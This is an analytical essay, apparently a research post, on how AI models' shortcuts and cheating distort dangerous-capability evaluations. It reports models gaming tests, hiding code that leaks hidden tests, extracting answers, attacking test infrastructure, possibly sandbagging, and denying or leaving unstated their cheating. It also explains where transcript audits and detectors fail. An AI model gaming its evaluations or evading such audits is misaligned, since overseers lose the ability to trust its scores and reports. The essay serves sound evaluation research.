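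Suppose a model passes 130 of 200 items and the detector flags 26 of those passes, or 20%. Counting the rest as clean gives 104 clean solves, or 52% of items, just over a 50% line. If the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected share of passes that used a shortcut is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.27, or about 35 passes. The detector caught about 21 of them and wrongly flagged about 5 clean passes. The corrected clean solve rate is about 47%, which is below the line.

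With these two figures, a detector overstates the number of shortcuts if they make up less than about 11% of passes, because false alarms outnumber misses, and understates it if they make up more. At a sensitivity of 80%, the errors in the example would cancel exactly, and the 52% figure would be correct.

The evaluators would therefore have to know the sensitivity well, and they can only estimate it from cases where someone has established the truth independently. If the 60% came from catching 12 of 20 known shortcuts, its 95% interval would run from 39% to 78%, and the formula would give a clean solve rate anywhere from 36% to 52%. Lee and colleagues consider an example in which a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives a positive verdict on 30% of a very large test set. They calculate that getting an interval narrower than 10 points would take about 200 hand-labelled cases.

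Poor detectors make the correction unstable as well as uncertain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result can swing widely when the detector's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor customer transactions, argues that without independent human checks, a detector that flags nothing doesn't put any limit on the true rate of problems. The study's own judge caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns.

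This applies to Opus 4.8's 20 clean passes under the milder ban. If Dreadnode's audit caught 60% of shortcuts and 23% of those passes had used one, the audit would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. That would leave about 15 clean solves, well above the line. If the audit caught only 20% of shortcuts, as many as 14 of the passes could have used one with the same 5% chance of none being flagged, and the model might be far below the line. Both detection rates are hypothetical. The actual audit probably caught much more than 20%, since the researchers noticed that their AI judge missed things in transcripts of more than 100 messages and added a search for suspicious commands, followed by human review.

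AISI has taken a step towards supplying these figures by testing its own monitor on cheating cases that its staff had identified by hand. This test can't measure how often the monitor misses shortcuts that people would also miss. AISI also expects that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, so a sensitivity measured on one model may not hold for the next.

### How one model got three time horizons

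METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far apart the bounds can be on a test that people use to judge dangerous capabilities. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks of that length in much less than two hours.

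METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. It then fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR's post of March 2026 sets out, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is equivalent to

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

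GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three counting rules:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
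|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is larger than METR's already wide error bars, which its January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons put at roughly a factor of two in each direction historically, and somewhat more for recent models. The upper end of the interval for the discard rule, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

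Counting the attempts as failures or as successes gives a lower and an upper bound, as on Cybench, but here in hours. Discarding them happens to give a figure between the two, but METR explains that this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. As with Opus 4.8, discarding attempts changed the test.

The spread is so large partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and none exceeds 30 hours. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations far beyond anything METR tested. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR reported when it announced the current suite that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

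As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. If there are only five 16-hour tasks, credit for one more raises the success rate on them to 65% and the horizon to 150 hours. METR's real curve uses all the tasks, which dampens the effect, but credit for a few long ones can still change the result a great deal. When METR left its public tasks out of the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few research engineering tasks on which the model did very well.

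METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the two higher estimates exceed that limit. The 11.3-hour estimate is below it, but assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it tried to cheat. METR looks for these attempts with AI tools, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. If this process missed a successful cheat on one of the longest tasks, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

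Whether the choice of rule would have changed the decision depends on where the threshold was. If a framework required stronger security at 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed below the threshold under METR's standard rule and crossed it under either of the other two. All three estimates would have crossed an eight-hour threshold, although the interval for the lowest estimate starts at five hours.

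Longer tasks would help with the extrapolation. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But evaluators would still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheated.

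METR still had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and concluded that the model hadn't. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, instead of choosing one of the three horizons. Both suggested the model was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research.

That judgement is reasonable, but it has weaknesses. The trend is poor evidence about a model that might depart from it, and the scores came from OpenAI, whose model was under review. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. A rule that named only a score, like Magic's, would have required METR to pick one of the three numbers.

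## Is an inflated score harmless if it only makes safeguards start early?

A cautious developer could use the highest of METR's three numbers. That would give GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model would then cross almost any threshold. If it is much weaker than that number suggests, the developer will have introduced safeguards too early, which most people would prefer to introducing them too late.

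The argument that inflated scores are harmless works well when a rule compares one model with a fixed threshold and triggers only more testing. It fails when a rule compares two models, and it doesn't account for errors that make scores too low.

### Why an early alarm looks safe

In the earlier formula, score = c + (1 − c)s, c is the share of items a model can solve by the intended route, and s is its chance of getting credit for each of the others through a shortcut. Since s can't be negative, the score can't be lower than c. A model that can solve half the items by the intended route will reach a 50% threshold whatever shortcuts it takes. The only effect shortcuts can have is to push weaker models over the threshold too.

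Shortcuts also make a low score more convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model that was free to look up answers still scored only 15%, it probably can't solve more than about 15% of the items by itself. An evaluator trying to show that a capability is absent doesn't need to know which correct answers came from shortcuts.

METR builds this caution into its template for smaller developers, which has companies set their thresholds conservatively and acknowledge that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy" for dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses a threshold, closer tests may then show that it is harmless.

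Missing a dangerous model can also cost far more than testing a safe one. Suppose a round of testing costs $2 million, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do $2 billion of damage. If the tests would reliably catch the danger, they are worth paying for whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,000.

### What a false alarm costs

Testing takes time as well as money. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most risks. A false alarm can also stop a company's work. According to METR, Magic promises that if its models pass 50% on LiveCodeBench before its dangerous-capability tests are ready, it will halt further development until the tests are ready. Under METR's template, a company halts development of its leading models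 if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the closer evaluation, that its security is adequate for the model's capabilities.

Companies can largely avoid these halts by preparing. Magic can write its tests before it needs them, and under the template, companies should forecast when they will reach a line and warn their staff. If a company's models keep improving, it would soon have needed to do the extra testing anyway. With s at 0.1, a 50% trigger goes off when the model can solve 44% of the items, which may be only one model generation early.

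That defence doesn't apply when a score threshold triggers safeguards directly. The hacking tier in METR's example framework for the EU, for instance, requires a company to check the identity of some users. If the score was inflated, security researchers would have to identify themselves to use abilities the model doesn't have, and the rule doesn't require a second test that would reveal the mistake.

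False alarms also make real ones harder to take seriously. Suppose a score of 50% on a test triggers safeguards, and only two of the models tested can really solve half the items. If shortcuts push another six over the threshold, six of the eight alarms are false. A developer who dismisses an alarm will be right three times out of four, but if every developer does so, they will miss both of the models the test was meant to identify.

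Some frameworks leave room for this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes xAI's statement that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The institute takes this to suggest that a bad result may not automatically stop a release. METR's template lets a company change its threshold scores if a committee approves the change at least two weeks in advance and the company publishes it. Outsiders could then at least see if a company had raised a threshold shortly after one of its models crossed it.

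The company might have a good reason to lower the score, such as a transcript full of downloaded solutions. But a developer has a much stronger motive to look for shortcuts when a score is just above the threshold than to look for errors that may have kept it just below. If it investigates only the scores it dislikes, nearly all its corrections will lower the score.

A developer who thinks a screening trigger has gone off by mistake can find out by running the closer tests, as long as those tests don't have the same weakness. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was a much closer test than a quick benchmark run, but cheating made that result unreliable too.

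### When the reference model took more shortcuts

Inflated scores can instead delay safeguards when a company compares a new model with one it already considers safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists such comparisons as a common type of assessment.

Suppose the reference model can solve 40% of the items on a hacking test and has a 30% chance of getting credit for each of the rest through a shortcut. The new model can solve 50% and has only a 5% chance on the rest. Their expected scores are

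reference model: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%

new model: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 52.5%

The new model is better at hacking but scores lower, so the company presumes that it is safe. The ranking is wrong because the reference model's score is 18 points too high, while the new model's is only 2.5 points too high. A careful audit of the new model alone would make the comparison worse, because removing its shortcut passes would lower its score to 50% and widen the reference model's false lead.

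The size of the possible error follows from the same formula. Since 1 − score = (1 − c)(1 − s), the new model scores no higher than the reference model as long as

(1 − c_new)(1 − s_new) ≥ (1 − c_ref)(1 − s_ref)

For the reference model in the example, the right-hand side is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The table shows how capable a new model can be before it exceeds that reference.

| New model's chance of credit by shortcut | Largest share of items it can solve without exceeding the reference score |
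|---|---|
| 0% | 58% |
| 5% | 55.8% |
| 15% | 50.6% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% |

The comparison is accurate only if both models have the same chance of getting credit by shortcut, 30% in this example. A new model that takes more shortcuts than the reference model triggers safeguards early, as it would with a fixed threshold. A new model that takes fewer shortcuts can be considerably more capable than the reference and still pass as safe.

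This could easily happen, because shortcut use can fall sharply from one model to the next, as it did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in CheatBench's tests. A company that trains its next model to be more honest could therefore weaken its safety comparison without noticing. Testing the old model with web access and the new one without it could have the same effect.

Dreadnode's results may also contain a case. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had equal pass rates, but Gemini had far more clean solves. If GPT-5.4 were the reference, Gemini would score no higher and might pass as equally safe. But GPT-5.4 might have solved some tasks without the shortcuts it used, so this may not be a real reversal.

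G42's clause is exposed to this error because it relies on open-source benchmarks, which any developer's training data may contain, and on another organisation's model. G42 may be unable to read the transcripts behind that model's scores or rerun the test on it in the same harness. If the comparison clears a G42 model by mistake, the company has no reason to start the in-depth evaluations it reserves for models it can't clear. The main protection is that the outside model must be "definitively" below the dangerous level. If the outside model is far below that level, a somewhat more capable G42 model may be safe too, but the clause doesn't specify how far below it has to be.

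The EU Code protects better against the error. A company can't use the comparison if it knows of a difference in capabilities that could materially raise the risk, so a company that had audited both models in the example would have to consider their clean solve rates. But a company that had never looked for shortcuts in the reference model's transcripts wouldn't know about the difference.

The Code also requires a safety margin for measurement errors, but in this example the margin would have to be at least 15 points to ensure that the new model was no more capable than the reference. With so few shortcuts, a new model exactly as capable as the reference would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 43%, which is 15 points below the reference score. The company couldn't work out that margin without estimating how often both models got credit through shortcuts. If the margin were too small, a more capable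 model could pass the comparison and be exempt from the independent external evaluation that might have revealed the problem.

The comparison is easiest to defend within a single family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. The two models probably share much of their training, and the company can test them in the same harness, so they may well take shortcuts at similar rates. But the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging", and it doesn't require the models to be so closely related.

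Evaluators can also compare models on more than scores. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from an earlier finding that small further improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. It then concluded that the new model's design, training incentives and access to tools and systems hadn't changed in ways critical to those risks. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the trend. Checking training incentives is particularly useful here because a change in them could also change how often a model takes shortcuts.

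Another safeguard is to limit how long a developer can rely on a favourable comparison with an earlier model. Under version 2.2 of its framework, since replaced, Anthropic did no further testing on a model unless it was "notably more capable" than the last model to be comprehensively assessed. But a model also counted as notably more capable once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A misleadingly low score could therefore delay the next full assessment, but not indefinitely.

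### Errors that make scores too low

Even with a fixed threshold, an inflated score may not trigger safeguards early, because models often don't get credit for everything they can solve. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse an item it could solve, and METR points out that someone could later find a prompt that gets around the refusal. Evaluators may give a model poor tools or instructions. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some tests reject correct work, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

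Sandbagging is particularly hard to rule out. Transformer reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility in its report on the model.

It is tempting to hope that these errors roughly cancel the effect of shortcuts. Let r be the share of solvable items on which the model gets no credit. The expected score becomes

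score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)s

If r and s are both 20%, three models would get these scores:

| Share of items the model can solve | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% |

The errors cancel only for the middle model. The weakest model's score is too high because there are many items it can't solve but can take shortcuts on, while the strongest model's score is too low because there are many items it can solve but can lose credit on. A threshold of 70% would miss a model that can solve 80% of the items. On a test of a dangerous capability, a score that is too low is probably most harmful for the strongest model.

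The total score can also be accurate even if individual results are wrong. Refusals lower scores mostly on items that look harmful, and looking up answers raises them mostly on items with published solutions. A model could reach 50% by copying flags from old competitions while refusing the attacks that worry the safety team most.

Correcting only one of the errors doesn't help either. If an audit removed the middle model's shortcut passes but left its refusals uncorrected, its score would fall from an accurate 50% to 40%. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one attempt to elicit a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. That is sensible if the main worry is weak elicitation, but a pass rate that includes shortcuts may overstate the model's ability to solve the items as intended.

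Removing shortcuts from a test can make it understate the danger. Turning off web access stops a model from looking up answers, but it also takes away a tool that the model may have in real use. The European Commission's chapter requires evaluators to match the expected conditions of use, including access to tools, and to match relevant attackers' skill at getting the best out of the model.

Whether an error is on the safe side also depends on whose score it affects.

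| Model | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test | Early alarm | Missed danger |
| The reference model | Missed danger | Early alarm |

METR's template may include reference scores that are too low. Its biology scores for o1-preview and o1 come from versions with OpenAI's safeguards in place. If those safeguards made the models refuse some questions, the scores understate the models' ability in biology, and a company that sets its thresholds well below them is even more cautious than it intended.

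### Can a shortcut itself show a dangerous capability?

Copying a flag from a write-up shows very little hacking skill, but a model that breaks into the system running the test may have shown more skill than the exercise required. A hacking exercise contains a flaw that its designers put there for the player to find. The test's own infrastructure may have no such flaw, and its builders tried to keep intruders out. AISI lists attacks on systems other than the intended target, including the one the model is running on, among the common kinds of cheating it sees.

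The model that AISI accidentally gave an impossible task tried to do this from an outside service. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its infrastructure had been less secure. Because the attempt failed, it is better evidence of persistence than of skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

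Evaluators can score a run like this as a failure on the item, which is METR's standard rule for cheating attempts. The item was supposed to measure a particular ability, and the model didn't demonstrate it. The rule treats every model alike and doesn't require evaluators to judge how impressive an exploit was. If they gave credit for clever break-ins, a score on a cryptography exercise might reflect some other skill.

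The drawback is that a very capable model that cheats can get a very low score. In the extreme case, a model that broke into the grading system on every item of a hacking test would score 0%, and a company that looked only at the score would conclude that the model couldn't hack.

The alternative is to record the run as separate evidence about what the model can do and whether it will break rules. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue that evaluators should report capability and the robustness of a model's behaviour separately instead of combining them into one safety score. Their argument concerns safety reporting in general, and they describe their audit of ten models as exploratory, so their work offers only indirect support for treating break-ins this way.

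Separate records need more judgement. Finding an answer left in a configuration file takes much less skill than discovering an unknown flaw in a well-protected server, although both bypass the test. Opportunities to break out also arise partly by accident, so one model may get a chance that another never had. These records can't easily be turned into a percentage, and a rule like Magic's couldn't use them.

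Using both approaches seems best. Evaluators can count the run as a failure on the item, so that the score keeps its meaning, and still treat a serious break-in as a reason for closer testing. Thresholds written in words can take such evidence into account directly. For example, a framework may have a tier for models that can carry out attacks that would take an expert eight hours. If a model carries out such an attack on the test's own servers, it makes little sense to ignore the result because nobody assigned the task.

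Willingness to cheat is harder to judge than skill. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models often described it as allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is stronger evidence that it was willing to break a rule it understood.

Test rates are also a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary work. In AISI's hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs. In about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, it took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to OpenAI figures reported by Transformer. The two figures measure different behaviour, so the gap between them doesn't show how much tests exaggerate.

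A falling rate isn't necessarily good news either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggested the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that evaluators can't determine whether this has happened through ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

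## How do evaluators check that a score measures the intended ability?

Evaluators can check construct validity with the kinds of evidence that psychologists use for their own tests. Bean and colleagues list the main ones. For a test of hacking skill, they would be:

- Face validity: the exercises look like hacking.
- Content validity: the exercises cover all the important parts of hacking. Of the 23 Cybench exercises in the Dreadnode study, 13 were cryptography puzzles, so a high score is weaker evidence about the other parts.
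- Ecological validity: the exercises resemble attacks on real systems.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict how well models will hack later on.
- Convergent validity: models that do well on this test also do well on other hacking tests.
- Discriminant validity: the scores track other hacking tests more closely than they track tests of, say, history.

A shortcut can leave most of this evidence intact. If the flags are online, the exercises still look like hacking and cover the right topics, and the scores may correlate well with those from another test whose flags are also online. The shortcut would mainly weaken predictive validity, which is hard to test for a dangerous capability, so evaluators mostly have to look for shortcuts directly.

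### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this evidence benchmark makers provide. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model then screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each one.

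The review led to an eight-part checklist. The table lists each part with a related count from the review, where there is one.

| Checklist | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, and nearly half of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can itself cause failures |
| Choose representative items | 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get |
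| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | No count |
| Use statistical methods | 16.0% gave error estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse errors | No count |
| Justify the test's validity | 53.4% offered some evidence |

The percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which may matter for safety decisions.

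Makers who follow the checklist study the items that models get wrong, to see whether something other than the intended ability caused the failures. That leaves a gap for a benchmark threshold, because shortcuts produce correct answers. The checklist also covers answers that leak into training data, but not whether a model could reach the answers or the grader during the test.

### Separating an ability from everything else in a score

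Evaluators can also compare scores from many tests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a single score can't support a claim about an ability such as reasoning. Researchers need a theory of how that ability relates to others, which psychologists call a nomological network. They can then check whether the scores fit the theory.

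Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to do this statistically. He started from a standard model in psychology,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one AI model's scores, f is its underlying abilities, L is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is whatever is peculiar to a single test. Two good hacking tests should both depend strongly on the same ability (convergent validity), and a history test should depend on it less (discriminant validity).

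When this method is applied to AI, what looks like a general ability may be little more than model size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Kearns therefore built a version in which a model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores. He fitted it to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test.

The standard method found one dominant factor, which rose with model size and accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle groups shared. In Kearns' version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and multi-step reasoning.

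His conclusion that the dominant factor was really size is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. His version also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. He got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) using the curve without size, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors also still rise with size. He also tested his method by predicting scores on held-back puzzle groups. Its error was smaller than an existing method's on 12 of the 19, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637).

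Even a mature version of the method would catch only some shortcuts. If a model had memorised one hacking test, its score on that test would be out of line with its other scores, and the method would treat the difference as specific to that test. But a model that was good at finding answers online would score higher on every test with web access, and the method would count that as hacking ability. The factors also have no natural unit, so they can't show whether a model can solve half of a test's items.

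### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

To find out whether a shortcut raised a particular score, evaluators have to examine individual runs. Shao and colleagues, who proposed the Mislead gap, divide the problem into three links:

Expose → Exploit → Mislead

The test first gives the model access to something it shouldn't have, such as an answer or control over the grader. The model then exploits that access to get credit, which people take as evidence of the intended ability.

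An exposed answer doesn't prove that a score is inflated. The model may never open the file that contains the answer, may read the file but submit something that doesn't draw on it, or may copy the answer and get no credit. A score can also be misleading when the model has exploited nothing. In one case, a grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

HackDetect, an audit method, checks each link against the records of a run. A filter first picks out suspicious events. An AI judge then considers them one at a time and must cite exactly where the records show the exposure, its use and the credit. A final check rejects any citation that doesn't match the records.

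In one task, for example, the model had to produce an efficient network for sorting numbers. The best design, with 60 comparisons, is public. The model submitted that design and got full marks, and its transcript contained no search for a design of its own. HackDetect classed the score as misleading.

The researchers applied the method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and confirmed problems in 431 (18%). More than three quarters of those came from Frontier Science, a set of science questions whose solutions models could find in published papers. The 494 runs examined from this benchmark had all passed, but 331 of them (67.0%) were misleading, mostly because the model had found the paper and copied from it. Those 331 runs were 34% of all 960 attempts at the benchmark.

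For five benchmarks, the researchers picked runs that already looked suspicious, so those percentages don't apply to the whole benchmarks. Five sets of runs had no confirmed cases, but four of those sets came from internal test suites, which outsiders can't check.

In five cases, they could also estimate how much of the score came from the shortcut. The table gives the gaps on a scale from 0 to 1.

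| What the test exposed | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's source | Models found the paper behind a science question | 0.447 |
| A pattern in how the test generates its data | The order of the variables revealed which ones caused which | 0.621 |
| Feedback during the task | Repeated scoring gave away information about the target | 0.835 |
| A flaw in the grading | A loophole in another team's benchmark | 0.859 |
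| A flaw in the grading | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |

These gaps show how much a shortcut can distort a score, but they aren't typical. The researchers built the second case to test their method, and another team reported the third and fourth. In the first case, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

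HackDetect's accuracy is better documented than that of most such detectors. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions (76% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. The earlier correction for detector error would raise the 67.0% to about 84%, but this estimate is rough because the sample included only 12 genuine solutions.

### Scores that need no ability at all

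A much cheaper check is to work out what a strategy with no ability would score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, which gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each one was unsafe. The headline metric is F1,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right and R is the share of unsafe records that it flags. A program that always answers "unsafe" flags every unsafe record, so R is 1. Its verdicts are right whenever a record is unsafe, which is 52.7% of the time, so P is 0.527 and F1 is 0.690.

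Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower than that, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702, while Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% and its published results imply a similar F1 of about 0.70.

Balanced accuracy separates these two models. It averages the share of unsafe records a model flags and the share of safe records it passes. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5, Llama gets 0.52 and o3-mini gets 0.76.

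A baseline like this shows when a threshold is too low to be evidence of the intended ability. If the threshold on R-Judge were an F1 of 0.65, a program that never looks at the records would pass. This error is dangerous because a high score on this test counts in a model's favour.

Baselines can't show whether a particular model used the trivial strategy, and they cover only the strategies that evaluators thought to try. On WMDP-Bio, for example, an evaluator who tried only blind guessing would have missed the gain from picking the longest option.

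### New items and impossible items

Evaluators can test a model on new questions to see whether its score depends on having seen the old ones. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret for this purpose, and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the published files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files, but one that can't may still have seen the questions on a web page that left the string out.

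New test items don't help if the same shortcut works on them. If the same people write them in the same way, the correct option may still be the longest, and the grader may still have the same flaw. Shao and colleagues warn that a refreshed set of tasks can keep the same leak. For example, if new science questions come from newly published papers, a model with a search tool could still find those papers.

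Other items are impossible to solve honestly. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues rewrote programming tasks so that a model could pass only by violating the instructions. Every pass is therefore a shortcut, and evaluators can identify it without reading a transcript. But like CheatBench's jigsaw task, this measures a model's willingness to take shortcuts, not how much shortcuts inflate its score.

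### Attacking the grader

Evaluators can also look for ways to cheat a benchmark before a model finds them. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an April 2026 audit in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that tried to earn credit without doing the tasks. It scored 100% on five of eight well-known agent benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, and about 98% and 73% on the other two. The researchers blame poor isolation, meaning the agent could reach the software that scored it.

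Some of the same researchers then automated the process. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an AI agent that examines a benchmark for known types of flaw and builds a working exploit. The benchmark's makers can fix the flaw and run BenchJack again. Reviewing transcripts, by contrast, reveals a flaw only after a model has exploited it, and by then someone may already have used the score in a decision.

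A working exploit proves that a model can get a high score without the ability, but in Shao and colleagues' terms, it establishes only exposure. The Berkeley agent's 100% doesn't show that any published score on those benchmarks is false, since the models that earned those scores may have solved the tasks. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because another attacker or a more capable model might succeed. These audits also focus on the test's software, so they can miss memorised answers or walkthroughs posted online.

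### Reading the transcripts

Transcript audits look at what a model really did. Kouremetis and colleagues checked every run in the Dreadnode study in four stages:

1. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole transcript and decided whether the model had cheated, citing the actions that showed it.
2. A program searched for suspicious patterns, such as web searches that named a competition or commands that looked for flag files. The researchers set it to flag too much rather than too little.
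3. Where the program had flagged something that the judge had not, the judge looked at that action again in context.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements, checked the flagged actions and spot-checked verdicts in which the judge had only medium confidence.

Reading a flag file is legitimate on the target server but a shortcut on the machine that runs the test, and a pattern search can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

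The AI judge had the opposite weakness, missing more in transcripts with over 100 messages, where a single search for flag files might be buried at step 200. The researchers found this by reading several hundred transcripts by hand, but give no figure for how much the judge missed. The average transcript had about 111 messages, so many were probably long enough to be affected.

The later stages don't fully make up for this. If the judge and the pattern search both found nothing, the run counted as clean, and normally no person would have looked at it. Both could have missed a model that searched for a distinctive phrase from an exercise without naming the competition or asking for a solution. The third stage also relies on the judge to recognise its own mistakes.

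Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models in the study, and five others came from its developer, Anthropic. An AI judge might rate itself and other models from its company more leniently, and the researchers don't report testing for that. The results show no obvious sign of it, since Anthropic's models had the highest rate of detected attempts under the baseline prompt.

### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

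A model's denial is poor evidence that it didn't cheat. When AISI questioned models after its hacking exercises, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Asking is still useful, because it is much quicker than other methods and an evaluator can check an admission against the transcript.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is less likely to mislead evaluators by accident, but it can be missing. AISI found that models often wrote no reasoning about their cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any for the action in question, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Outside evaluators can face the same problem with any closed model.

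Dreadnode's results support this. Under the strictest ban, models tried to cheat in about 43 runs and mentioned the ban before breaking it in only 7 of them. An auditor who searched the models' reasoning for such remarks would have missed about five in six attempts, though other parts of the reasoning might still have revealed what the models were planning.

Actions are therefore the most reliable evidence of a shortcut, and reasoning and self-reports can help explain them.

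### What a clean audit proves

A clean audit means that a particular detector found no shortcuts. This result is more reassuring when the detector is more sensitive, but its sensitivity can differ greatly between kinds of shortcuts.

Suppose a model passes 12 items, three of them by copying a published solution. A detector that catches 76% of copied solutions, as HackDetect did in its test, would miss all three only 1.4% of the time (0.24³) if its misses were independent. They may not be, because a detector that misses one unusual search will probably miss similar ones.

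If the model had memorised the three answers instead, HackDetect might well have missed them all. In three of the labelled Frontier Science runs, a model without tools answered from memory. HackDetect flagged none of these runs, and its makers treat such cases as outside its scope.

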